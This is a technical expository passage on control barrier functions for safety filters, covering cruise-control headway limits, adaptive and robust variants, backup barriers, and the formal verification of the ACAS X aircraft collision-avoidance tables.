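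For this reason they define the guarantee through input signals instead of feedback rules. From any state with h > 0, and for any fraction θ below 1, some signal must keep h above the decay curve that starts at θh(0). The continuous functions that provide this guarantee are exactly the *viscosity CBFs*, which satisfy the inequality in a weakened sense. They can have kinks, as the distance to the nearest of several obstacles does. At a kink, the inequality is tested with the slopes of smooth functions that touch h from above. Viscosity CBFs are also the time-independent members of a family of Hamilton–Jacobi value functions, so a value function computed with a suitable discount can serve as a barrier even where it has no gradient.

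### Brakes that are too weak

In the first simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car doing 10 m/s, with a desired speed of 22 m/s. It reaches 22 m/s when traffic permits, slows to the lead car's speed when necessary, and satisfies the headway rule throughout. However, it accelerates and brakes harder than the usual comfort limits allow, because the program doesn't limit the wheel force.

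A limit on braking can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the brakes give at most 3 m/s². If the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 45 m behind a car doing 15 m/s, full braking gives ḣ = −10 + 1.8 × 3 = −4.6. No admissible input satisfies the inequality at this state, whatever α is, so h = D − 1.8v is not a valid CBF for this car. Under full braking, h keeps falling until the closing speed drops to 5.4 m/s, a total drop of 4.6²/(2 × 3) = 3.5 m. At these initial speeds, the car therefore needs a gap of at least 48.5 m to keep h from becoming negative.

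For closing speeds above 5.4 m/s, a barrier that takes the limit into account is

h_F = D − 1.8v − (v − v_l − 5.4)²/6.

Full braking keeps h_F constant, so an admissible input exists wherever h_F ≥ 0. The table compares the highest acceleration that each barrier allows for a car travelling at 25 m/s behind one at a constant 15 m/s, with α(h) = h/2.

| Gap (m) | Limit from h (m/s²) | Limit from h_F (m/s²) |
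|---|---|---|
| 70 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 60 | −1.39 | −1.28 |
| 50 | −4.17 | −2.78 |
| 48.53 | −4.58 | −3.00 |
| 45 | −5.56 | outside the set |

This formula is one case of a barrier that Ames, Xu and colleagues derive for all combinations of speeds and braking limits in *Supplemental material for “Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs”*. They find the worst loss of headway while both cars brake as hard as they can. If drag is ignored, the resulting set is the largest one compatible with the headway rule and the brakes. It is therefore the viability kernel of the headway constraint, with the lead car's braking as the disturbance, just as d ≥ v²/2a was the kernel for the car and the wall. They also give a simpler, conservative formula that ignores how the required headway shrinks as the car slows. In this example it requires 61.7 m instead of 48.5 m, so it would not certify a car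 at 60 m.

In further simulations with forces limited to a quarter of the car's weight, the car brakes earlier, takes longer to reach its desired speed and satisfies both the headway rule and the force limits. It follows the car ahead more closely with the optimal barrier than with the conservative one. Ames, Xu and colleagues prove that the quadratic program gives a Lipschitz controller when forces are unlimited, but state that they cannot yet assure this with force limits, so the proof for these simulations lacks a step.

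### What the lead car might do

All the figures so far assume that the lead car holds its speed. If it may brake at 3 m/s², the optimal barrier requires a gap of 71.5 m and the conservative one 111.7 m. The car at 60 m is then outside the certified set, even though the filter's decision seemed comfortably safe. The formulas also assume no reaction delay. When the car is closing at 10 m/s, each half-second of delay adds 5 m to the required gap.

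Allowing for the lead car's hardest possible braking makes the following car stay far behind. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) instead estimates a braking bound from data. The bound is a high quantile of the lead car's braking in 10,000 acceleration samples, corrected for the finite sample, and it replaces the true maximum. It averages 2.1 m/s², against a worst case of 8 m/s², so at a given state the following car may accelerate 5.9 m/s² more than under the worst-case filter.

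The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The system has at least an 80% chance of staying in the safe set for ten steps of 0.01 seconds, with 85% confidence that the samples were good enough. Over a full second, the same one-step bound guarantees only about an 11% chance. The simulations went much better than guaranteed, with 99.97% of trials meeting the 80% target, compared with only 52% without the finite-sample correction. But the simulation gives the lead car a new, independent acceleration every 0.01 seconds, whereas a real driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking. Lee and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover such dependence over time.

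### Telling a bad set from a bad formula

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a function a *candidate* CBF until someone has proved the inequality under the true input limits. Kim argues that many robotics papers take a candidate from geometry and cite the invariance theorem, but skip that proof. In effect, they guarantee only that the robot is safe if a safe controller exists.

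When a filter has no admissible input, *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) calls the infeasibility *intrinsic* if the set is not controlled invariant, and *representational* if the set is controlled invariant but h or α is poorly chosen. The car with weak brakes has the intrinsic kind, so another formula for the set D ≥ 1.8v will not help. The designer has to shrink the set or fit better brakes.

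Even when the safe set is controlled invariant, the filter can have no admissible input at some states because α is too small. Their example is ẋ = νx(1 − x²) + xu, with u between −ν/4 and ν/4 and the safe set from −1 to 1. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = νh/4, some states inside the set have no admissible input, but doubling α gives every state one. A larger α loosens the inequality at every state in the interior. This is dangerous when the set contains states from which no input can keep the system safe, because the filter then lets the system drift into them.

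The value of h does not measure how safe a state is. Multiplying h by any positive smooth function leaves the set unchanged, and Lin and colleagues prove that a valid CBF can be modified to take any positive value and any gradient at finitely many interior states and still be valid. They propose measuring, at each boundary point, the ratio of the control authority needed to stay in the set to the authority available. A set is controlled invariant exactly when this ratio is at most 1 everywhere on its boundary. For the car at 45 m, the ratio is 10/5.4 = 1.85, so the car would need brakes 1.85 times as strong. The ratio grows with closing speed, reaching 3.7 at 20 m/s, so no finite improvement in the brakes can guarantee that the car keeps to the plain headway rule unless speeds are bounded.

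With one barrier and separate limits on each input, it is easy to check whether a given state has an input that satisfies the inequality. If the inequality fails even when every input is at the limit that raises h fastest, no allowed input can satisfy it. General-purpose solvers do not always distinguish infeasible problems from feasible ones, and may simply fail to converge. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact procedure that needs at most 2n breakpoint events for n inputs. Combined with verified arithmetic, the procedure certifies a command, certifies that none is feasible, or leaves the case unresolved because of rounding. Such a test covers only the current state, so it does not rule out the filter having no solution a second later.

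### Constraints on position alone

The headway rule contains the car's speed, so acceleration affects ḣ directly. With a rule about distance alone, acceleration appears only in the second derivative. For example, if a car at distance d from a wall approaches it at speed v, the barrier h = d has ḣ = −v, which does not contain the driver's input. Such a constraint has *relative degree* two, so the input does not affect whether the ordinary inequality holds at a given state.

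The usual remedy is a *high-order* CBF, which applies the barrier idea twice. Define a new function ḣ + κh, with κ a positive constant, and require it to satisfy a barrier inequality of its own. The result is

ḧ + 2κḣ + κ²h ≥ 0,

which does contain the input. With unlimited inputs this works, but limits can defeat it. Take the car from the previous section, 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s², which has to brake fully at once. With κ = 1 the inequality reads b − 40 + 40 ≥ 0, where b is the braking rate, so it permits the car to coast. It will later require up to 7.4 m/s², more than the brakes can give.

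Putting the braking distance into the barrier, as the kernel formula does, works in such a case, but retuning κ does not. Lin and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to stay within a corridor, and doubled κ from 4 to 8 when the filter first had no solution. This restored a solution for a while, but the vehicle still left the corridor. It also left when it braked fully from the start.

Kim measured how much tuning matters by sending a simulated robot past ten obstacles, 100 times for each setting, with its acceleration limited to 5 m/s². With a high-order CBF, the robot never collided at gains of 1 or 2, but it collided in up to 82% of runs at a gain of 5. With a simple rule that the predicted next position must be free of obstacles, it collided in 87 to 93% of runs. No method led to collisions when the controller set the robot's velocity directly, because such a robot can stop instantly.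 Demonstrations on robots of that kind are therefore weak evidence for a method meant for vehicles with inertia.

An input can also lose its influence on ḣ at only some states, which may be harmless. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives the example of a point with position x₁, velocity x₂ and unrestricted acceleration, whose state (x₁, x₂) must stay outside the ellipse x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² = 1. On the line x₁ = 2x₂ the input has no effect on ḣ, but ḣ equals 3x₂² there, so the state moves away from the ellipse whatever the input, and the inequality holds for every α.

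### Several constraints and finite update rates

With several barriers, a single input has to satisfy all the inequalities at once. Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, include this requirement in their definition of a valid collection of barriers, because barriers that are each valid separately can leave no input that satisfies them all. Suppose a van is close behind the car and a second barrier forbids braking harder than 1 m/s². At 60 m, the headway barrier requires braking of at least 1.39 m/s², so the car has no admissible input.

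Constraints can sometimes be proved compatible by finding one input that satisfies all of them. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) does this for two limits on workload and a limit on deviation from a baseline, showing that zero input meets all three. Zero input doesn't work for a car closing on slower traffic, because the car has to brake.

Xu and colleagues had to make cruise control and lane keeping work together. The two interact because forward speed enters the steering equations and sideways motion affects forward speed. They wrote a contract under which each module keeps the quantities that the other depends on within set bounds, and they built each barrier to hold for every value within those bounds. A quadratic program then combines the barriers with the ordinary controllers.

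Without such a proof, a barrier filter can still allow collisions. In Kim's study of a robot in a simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, a learned controller collided in 19.4% of runs, and adding a barrier filter reduced this to 10.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that can become incompatible under the robot's input limits, and to errors from applying the filter in discrete steps.

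The theorem assumes that the controller updates continuously, but a computer holds each input fixed until the next update. A design that checks safety only at the updates can miss a violation between them, according to *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023). *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a margin to the inequality, proportional to the update interval and to the fastest rate at which h can change. If h cannot change faster than 15 m/s, ten updates a second require a margin of about 1.5 m, and a hundred require about 0.15 m. This margin keeps the system safe between updates as well. The method also handles constraints of higher relative degree, since it compares h at successive updates and takes no derivative with respect to the input.

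### Barriers built from a backup plan

The force-limited barrier for the car could be derived in a few pages of algebra, but for most systems nobody can write one down. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that finding a small controlled invariant set is often much easier than proving that the whole constraint set is one. A *backup CBF* starts from such a small set, called the backup set, and enlarges it by simulation. The designer supplies the backup set and a fixed backup controller that keeps the system in it. At each moment the filter simulates the system under the backup controller from the current state over a finite time. The state is certified if the simulated path satisfies the constraints throughout and ends in the backup set. The certified states form a controlled invariant set, so at least one admissible input always exists, namely the backup controller's.

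In cruise control behind a car at constant speed, the backup set can be the states with adequate headway and a speed no higher than the lead car's. The backup controller brakes at 3 m/s² until the speeds match, which takes 3.3 seconds from a closing speed of 10 m/s. Simulating this manoeuvre certifies every gap of at least 48.5 m, the same threshold as the formula gave, because full braking is the best response. Braking at only 2 m/s² would raise the threshold to 55.2 m. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, compared such sets with ones computed by Hamilton–Jacobi methods and found that a good backup policy gives close to the largest possible set in many practical problems. The simulation has to reproduce the controller as it will run, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) redefines the certified set for a backup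 controller that holds each input constant between updates.

Safari and Hoagg object that a fixed backup controller leaves much of the safe set unused, and that a filter that enforces only the current inequality can steer the system into avoidable conflicts. Their *predicted-flow* CBF applies to a whole planned trajectory with adjustable parameters. One barrier keeps the predicted path within the constraints, and another requires it to end in a backup set. An adjustable time shift changes how much of the plan remains. A single convex optimisation computes the current input, the changes to the plan and the shift. Safari and Hoagg prove that this optimisation always has a solution if the designer knows a backup set and a valid barrier for it.

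The method was tested against three others on a wheeled robot crossing a dense field of obstacles, with 100 trials for each method. It reached the goal most often, never violated a constraint and needed the least computing time. The proof assumes that the robot will follow the predicted path, which requires an accurate model of its dynamics.

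## Controllers that learn their own dynamics while running

A barrier filter computes ḣ from a model, so an error in the model becomes an error in the safety condition. The car in the previous section, travelling at 25 m/s and 60 m behind another at 15 m/s, had to slow down at 1.39 m/s² or more. Drag provides 0.17 m/s² of that. If the model overestimates drag by a factor of ten, at 1.7 m/s², the filter lets the engine add 0.31 m/s² of forward acceleration. The car then speeds up at 0.14 m/s² when it should be slowing down.

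An adaptive controller corrects such parameters while it runs, but the car has to be safe before the correction is complete. The usual proofs in adaptive control do not ensure this. They use a function that adds the state's distance from its target to the error in the parameter estimates, and show that the state eventually settles at the target. Taylor and Ames (2019) point out in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* that the state may grow large along the way as long as the estimation error shrinks, so a car could hit the one in front even though the proof holds.

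*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example of the problem. A boat is x metres upstream of a weir. The current carries it towards the weir at an unknown constant speed θ, and the engine drives it away at speed u, so ẋ = u − θ. The constraint is x ≥ 0, and the controller has an estimate θ̂ of the current. With h = x and α(h) = h/2, the ordinary filter requires u ≥ θ̂ − x/2. If the estimate is 1 m/s too low and the engine supplies only the minimum speed the filter requires, the boat goes over the weir and settles 2 m beyond it.

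### An update law that keeps the system safe

Taylor and Ames consider dynamics of the form

ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u,

where the designer knows the functions f, F and g but not the constant parameters θ. For the boat, F = −1. Their *adaptive control barrier function* (aCBF) is a function h_a(x, θ̂) that may depend on the estimate as well as the state. A required stopping distance, for example, depends on the estimated grip of the road. The safe set h_a ≥ 0 then changes shape as the controller learns.

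With a single parameter, let e = θ − θ̂ be the estimation error. The proof follows the combined function

H = h_a − e²/(2Γ),

where the *adaptation gain* Γ is a positive number that sets how fast the estimate changes. Nobody can compute H while the system runs, because e is unknown, but the proof only needs its sign. If H ≥ 0, then h_a is at least e²/(2Γ), so the state is in the safe set.

Suppose first that h_a does not depend on the estimate, and write h′ for its gradient with respect to x. Since θ is constant, e changes at the rate −dθ̂/dt, and

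Ḣ = h′(f + Fθ̂ + gu) + e(h′F + (1/Γ) dθ̂/dt).

The first term contains only quantities that the controller knows. The second contains the unknown error, and the update law

dθ̂/dt = −Γh′F

makes it zero, whatever the error is. The controller then chooses u so that the first term is non-negative. H never decreases, so if it starts non-negative it stays non-negative. When h_a does depend on the estimate, Ḣ has one more term, which cancels if the condition on u uses θ̂ − Γ ∂h_a/∂θ̂ in place of θ̂. The function h_a is an aCBF if some admissible input satisfies this condition for every possible value of the parameter.

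H must also be non-negative at the start. If the initial error is at most c, choosing Γ ≥ c²/(2h_a) guarantees this, with h_a evaluated at the starting state. A system that starts close to the boundary, or with a poor estimate, therefore has to adapt quickly.

Unlike most learning rules, this update law doesn't compare predictions with measurements. For the boat, h′F = −1, so the estimated current rises steadily at rate Γ, whatever the real current is. The estimate becomes more cautious but need not approach the true value. Taylor and Ames use a second estimate for tracking the desired speed, because a single estimate may be unable to follow both update laws at once.

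### Why the condition is too strict

The aCBF condition requires that the modelled h_a never decrease, which is as strict as the 2007 version of the control barrier function. The boat's engine would always have to match the full estimated current, even though drifting a little would do no harm.

It is tempting to allow h_a to fall at the rate α(h_a), as an ordinary CBF does, but then the proof breaks. It would need Ḣ ≥ −α(H), and since H is smaller than h_a, the bound −α(h_a) is too weak. Taylor and Ames show that safety can really fail in this case. Their example is ẋ = θ + u with h_a = 1 − x², so that x must stay between −1 and 1. Under a controller that satisfies the relaxed condition,

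ẋ = e + ½xα(1 − x²),  ė = −2Γx.

Without the α term, position and error would oscillate like a weight on a spring. The α term pushes x outward when it is inside the interval and inward when it is outside, so the oscillation grows until it crosses the boundary. This happens for every differentiable α and every gain, from every starting state the theorem would need to cover except exact equilibrium.

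As a practical remedy, Taylor and Ames make the barrier constant except in a strip near the boundary. Outside the strip its gradient is zero, so any input satisfies the condition and the estimate stops changing. They tested this on cruise control with the headway rule D ≥ 1.8v and three unknown friction coefficients, each initially estimated at ten times its true value. A simple speed controller broke the headway rule, and the adaptive filter prevented this. A controller with an ordinary barrier and no adaptation also broke the rule and settled at the wrong speed. With separate adaptive estimates for safety and tracking, the car kept the required headway and reached the desired speed.

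A drawback of the strip is that it can make the input switch rapidly between two values, as Lopez and colleagues show with the boat example. When the boat drifts into the strip, the estimate rises until it exceeds the real current and the engine pushes the boat out again. Outside the strip the engine switches off, the current carries the boat back, and the engine restarts at full estimated strength. The input is also not Lipschitz, so the usual invariance theorem does not cover it.

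### A margin for the largest possible error

The *robust adaptive* CBF of Lopez and colleagues restores the freedom to approach the boundary. They assume a known bound ϑ on the estimation error, which holds at all times if the controller keeps the estimate within the known range of the parameter. The error term in H is then at most

m = ϑ²/(2Γ).

The new condition lets the modelled barrier h_r fall at the rate α(h_r − m). Since H is at least h_r − m, this gives Ḣ ≥ −α(H), the inequality that was missing before. A system that starts in the smaller set h_r ≥ m therefore never leaves the original set h_r ≥ 0.

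Suppose the current is between 0 and 4 m/s, so the error is at most 4 m/s, and the gain is 80. The margin is then 16/160 = 0.1 m. In the worst case, the current is 4 m/s, the estimate is 0 and the boat is 0.1 m from the weir with its engine off. The boat drifts towards the weir at 4 m/s at first, but the estimate rises by 80 m/s every second and reaches the true value after 0.05 seconds. If the engine matches the estimate throughout, the average drift is 2 m/s and the boat covers exactly 0.1 m. The margin has the same form as the braking distance v²/2a, with the error in place of the speed and the gain in place of the deceleration.

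The boat enters the margin in this example, although Lopez and colleagues' theorem states that the smaller set is invariant. Their proof establishes only H ≥ 0, which keeps h_r above e²/(2Γ) but not above m. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* that invariance of sets defined by the largest error can be derived in discrete time but not in continuous time. The guarantee for the original set still holds.

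A higher gain reduces the margin, but Lopez and colleagues warn that very fast adaptation has well-known side effects. They prefer to reduce the error bound, which is squared in the formula. Cutting the bound from 4 to 0.4 at the same gain reduces the boat's margin from 0.1 m to 0.001 m.

### Ruling out parameter values with data

*Set-membership estimation* shrinks the bound by discarding every parameter value that contradicts a measurement. If the engine drives the boat at 2 m/s and its measured speed away from the weir is 1 m/s, accurate to 0.2 m/s, the current must be between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s. The controller keeps only the values in both this range and the old one, so the largest possible error is now 0.4 m/s. The range never grows, and it always contains the true value if the stated accuracy is correct. The boat also gains room well beyond the margin, because its cautious estimate now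 stops at 1.2 m/s instead of rising to 4 m/s.

Lopez and colleagues simulated an aircraft flying a half loop with a pitch-rate limit of 50° per second and two unknown aerodynamic parameters. The robust adaptive filter removed the rapid switching, but by itself it kept the aircraft about as far below the limit as the older method did. Adding set-membership estimation let the aircraft use 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate and shrank the error bounds on the two parameters by 63.0% and 90.5%.

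In a second simulation, in which the aircraft followed a gentle oscillation, the bounds shrank by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the motion revealed less about the parameters. Lopez and colleagues state in a theorem that the margin eventually vanishes, but they prove only that it cannot grow. Shrinking it to zero generally requires *persistent excitation*, meaning motion varied enough to keep revealing every parameter. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (2024) includes this requirement in its title. The requirement can conflict with the task, since following another car at a steady speed reveals little about a car's own drag.

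*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) bases the safety margin on an error the controller can measure. The controller simulates an ideal version of the system alongside the real one and keeps the ideal version far enough inside the safe set to allow for the gap between the two. Adaptive control can close this gap even if the parameter estimates never become correct, so the buffer shrinks to a small preset value without special manoeuvres or high gains. However, the safe set has to be wide enough for the initial uncertainty, so the method may not work in a narrow passage. The paper's second design removes this condition by assuming the worst parameters near the boundary and the ideal model further away, with a gradual transition between them.

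*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) also proves invariance without persistent excitation. Its update law combines a safety barrier, a tracking objective and the parameter error in one function. The guarantee holds even with bounded errors in the measured rate of change of the state, which helps because sensors seldom measure that rate directly. At every state, the filter allows every input that a worst-case robust filter allows.

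### When the state is uncertain too

All these filters assume that the controller knows the state exactly. A real controller uses an estimate from sensors, and if that estimate places a robot further from a wall than it is, the filter permits too much. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, deal with this by strengthening the ordinary CBF inequality to

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + γ₁b + γ₂b²,

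where b is the strength of the input's effect on ḣ, and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants.

An error in the estimated state makes the controller apply a slightly wrong input. If the input is off by at most d, ḣ is too low by at most bd. When d ≤ γ₁, the term γ₁b offsets this loss and the original safe set stays invariant. When d is larger, the remaining loss is at most (d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so the system stays in a slightly larger set. For example, if γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, α(h) = h/2 and d = 2, the remaining loss is at most ¼ and h never falls below −½.

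The designer can build this filter without knowing how large the errors will be, but needs a bound on them to know which set the filter protects. If inputs are unlimited, the filter has a solution whenever an ordinary CBF exists. The older *measurement-robust* CBF needs the error bound in advance and may have no solution even then. In one simulation that started just outside the safe set, large enough errors made the state grow without limit under the older filter, but it stayed bounded under the new one.

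Nanayakkara and colleagues also simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor, with errors chosen to make its position look safer than it was. An ordinary CBF failed at errors as small as 0.1. The strengthened filter kept the robot in the corridor for errors up to a threshold that depended on γ₁ and γ₂. But with both set to 2 and an error of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle and hardly followed its intended path. Very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ can even reduce the tolerated error, because they make the input change sharply when the estimated state changes slightly. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) instead adjusts the two robustness terms while the robot runs.

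### What the designer must know at the start

The adaptive barriers above assume that the designer knows the form of the dynamics but not all of its parameters. For the boat, the designer knows that the current is the same everywhere. If the current instead varies with position in an unknown way, a *Gaussian process* can estimate it from data, giving a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at each state. The filter must then keep the boat safe for every value within βσ(x) of the mean. As *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) explains, the true function lies in this band with high probability if β and the *kernel* are suitable. The kernel encodes how smoothly the function is expected to vary. If it assumes too much smoothness, the band can be too narrow near a sudden rapid where the boat has no data yet.

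The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it relies on an assumption about smoothness instead of a known formula. Computing time is another limit. For basic training, it grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Controllers that learn online therefore need approximations.

The boat's designer also knew exactly how the engine affects its speed. A worn engine might deliver only part of the commanded thrust, and a strong current might exceed what it can deliver at all. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) covers both problems by allowing unknown parameters in the effect of the inputs, as well as in the rest of the dynamics, and by respecting input limits. Its filter simulates a backup controller with the estimated model, then tightens the safety conditions to account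 for how parameter errors affect the simulated path. This is the broadest of these extensions for systems with a known form, but it still needs a certified error bound for each parameter.

The assumption that the unknown parameters stay constant is harder to drop. Suppose that data have narrowed the boat's current to between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s, and then rain raises it to 2 m/s. The controller still keeps its estimate at or below 1.2 m/s, and the margin is only 0.001 m. With α(h) = 10h, the boat can settle about 8 cm past the weir. The next measurement would show that the stored range no longer holds, but it would not supply a safe input.

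One solution is to treat the changing part of a parameter as a bounded disturbance. Liu and colleagues do this in a cruise-control simulation where the car must learn its drag coefficient and the speed of the car ahead. They model that speed as a constant plus a variation of up to 5 m/s, and also allow for wind. The adaptive controller kept a safe headway with their filter but not without it. Two more conservative methods also kept a safe headway, but they reacted later and braked harder from about 7 seconds onward. The filter works with any estimator that supplies a point estimate, a set containing the true parameters and a limit on how far the estimate can jump.

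In this simulation, disturbances alone require the predicted headway barrier to be at least 1.1 m at each next step, and better parameter estimates cannot reduce this margin. The disturbance bound and the initial parameter range must both come from physics or earlier tests. If the initial range excludes the true value, the guarantee is void from the start, and set-membership estimation cannot correct the error because it only narrows the range.

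## Aircraft collision avoidance and the proof of a safety invariant

Engineers designed the controllers in the earlier examples around a safety condition, but they designed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) first and worked out afterwards which of its decisions were safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed the collision avoidance system that large airliners carry. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an *advisory*, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" or "do not descend". Otherwise it reports "clear of conflict". It picks the advisory with the best score in a huge table, which its designers computed by optimising a probabilistic model of encounters. The model penalises near-collisions heavily. It also penalises alerts slightly, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them.

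### From a forbidden zone to a safe region

Two aircraft must never be within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same time. Write r for the horizontal distance and h for the intruder's height above the pilot's own aircraft. The constraint set is then

|r| > 500 or |h| > 100.

Suppose the aircraft are at equal altitude, flying head-on and closing at 500 ft/s, and an advisory makes the pilot's aircraft climb at 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min) immediately. At a separation of 2,500 ft, 4 seconds remain before the intruder enters the zone, and the climb gains exactly 100 ft. This is the last safe moment. At 2,400 ft the climb gains only 95 ft, so the state is allowed but this advisory no longer works. For other altitudes, the condition is

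h < r/20 − 125.

An intruder 50 ft below, for instance, leaves the pilot until 1,500 ft.

An aircraft takes time to reach its climb rate. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) assume that the pilot reacts within a set delay and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. They trace the lowest path that still complies with a climb advisory. An intruder is safe if it stays outside the zone around every point on or above that path. The table applies their formulas to the same encounter.

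| What the pilot does | Separation needed (ft) |
|---|---|
| Climbs at 25 ft/s immediately | 2,500 |
| Accelerates upward at g/4 until climbing at 25 ft/s | 3,280 |
| Flies level for 3 s, then does the same | 4,780 |
| Accelerates downward at g/3 for 3 s, then does the same | 9,030 |

The last pilot has begun a descent and needs several seconds just to reverse it.

Encounters that are not head-on reduce to this case if both aircraft hold a straight horizontal course. If the aircraft would pass 300 ft apart horizontally, the zone's half-width along the line of approach shrinks from 500 ft to √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft. If they would pass more than 500 ft apart, no climb is needed.

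### A logic for programs and motion

A proof about ACAS X has to cover both the system's discrete decisions and the aircraft's continuous motion. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL) does this by modeling both in one program. Besides ordinary assignments and loops, its programs can choose a value arbitrarily, continue only if a test succeeds, or follow a differential equation for any length of time. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the program α. Since the motion may stop at any moment, proving that P holds at the end of every run also proves that it holds throughout the motion.

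Slightly simplified, the model has the form

safe → [(choose an advisory; test that it is safe; choose an acceleration; fly)\*] (|r| > 500 or |h| > 100).

"Safe" stands for the region derived above, and "fly" for the equations of motion together with the condition that the pilot complies. The star lets the loop repeat any number of times, so the time horizon is unbounded. Proving the formula requires an inductive invariant that rules out a near-collision, and the safe region is one. The test preserves this invariant when the advisory changes, so it remains to show that the motion preserves it too.

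A *differential invariant* makes it possible to prove that a property holds throughout the motion without solving the differential equations. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) states that a quantity that starts at zero stays zero if its derivative is zero throughout the motion. A similar rule covers inequalities, where a quantity that starts negative stays negative if its derivative is never positive.

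For the immediate climb, the function p = h − r/20 + 125 is negative exactly when the advisory is safe. Since r falls at 500 ft/s and h at 25 ft/s, p changes at the rate −25 + 25 = 0. If p starts negative, it therefore stays negative, and when r reaches 500 ft the intruder is more than 100 ft below. If the pilot climbs faster, p falls, so it still stays negative. Requiring that p never increase is stricter than Nagumo's theorem, which restricts the derivative only on the boundary, but it needs no condition on the gradient.

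Jeannin and colleagues described each region in two ways. The implicit description quantifies over every future moment and was easier to use in the safety proof. The explicit description is a list of inequalities in the current state, which a computer can check quickly. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, to prove the two descriptions equivalent. The proofs use symbols for speeds, delays and accelerations, so the results also apply to later versions of ACAS X with different values.

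### Checking the real tables

The theorem covers any system whose advisories all pass the test, but ACAS X was not built to meet that condition. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore compared the safe regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test while another advisory would have passed. Assuming a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The other 97.7% include states in which no advisory passes, so not all of them are safe.

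In one counterexample from the later paper, the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft above, closing at 200 ft/s and descending at 25 ft/s. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 ft/s. If both continue, they reach the same altitude well before they meet, and they pass about 560 ft apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off in response is only about 30 ft below the intruder when they meet.

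The ACAS X designers objected that many such cases were false alarms. The system often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it later, whereas in the proof the pilot follows the first one forever. Jeannin and colleagues responded with a weaker condition, under which an advisory is *safeable* if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. They proved a region correct for this condition as well and repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about 8 days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. Depending on the combination, between 32 and 899 million counterexamples remained, at most 0.14% of the points.

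These cases are more serious because the system may have no way to correct its first advisory. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 ft above and coming down at 3,000 ft/min. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent advisory requires only 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder catches up. An advisory to climb would have avoided the conflict.

The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of safety. In the runs with the gentlest flying, the number of safeable counterexamples fell from 266 million with an immediate response to 32 million with the longest delay, although a slow pilot isn't safer. With a longer delay, fewer states have any advisory that passes, and a state without one doesn't count as a counterexample. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary for safety, so some counterexamples pose no danger.

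After Jeannin and colleagues traced one harmful "do not climb" advisory to inaccurate estimates of the time until the aircraft would meet, the developers began improving those estimates. The developers had already found the 4,000 ft case through simulation and were addressing it in a later revision. They tolerated some other cases to keep the number of alerts down. The researchers turned many of the counterexamples into stress tests for the full system.

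The comparison did not prove ACAS X safe, because in flight the system interpolates between grid points and can choose an advisory inside a cell that is not the best at any of the cell's corners. One proposed remedy was to check each advisory in flight and replace any that fails, much as a safety filter does. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues later constructed a controller from such proofs, with a safety guarantee for unbounded time under the model's assumptions.

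### What a proof about the network leaves out

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal advisories to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its table needed over 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

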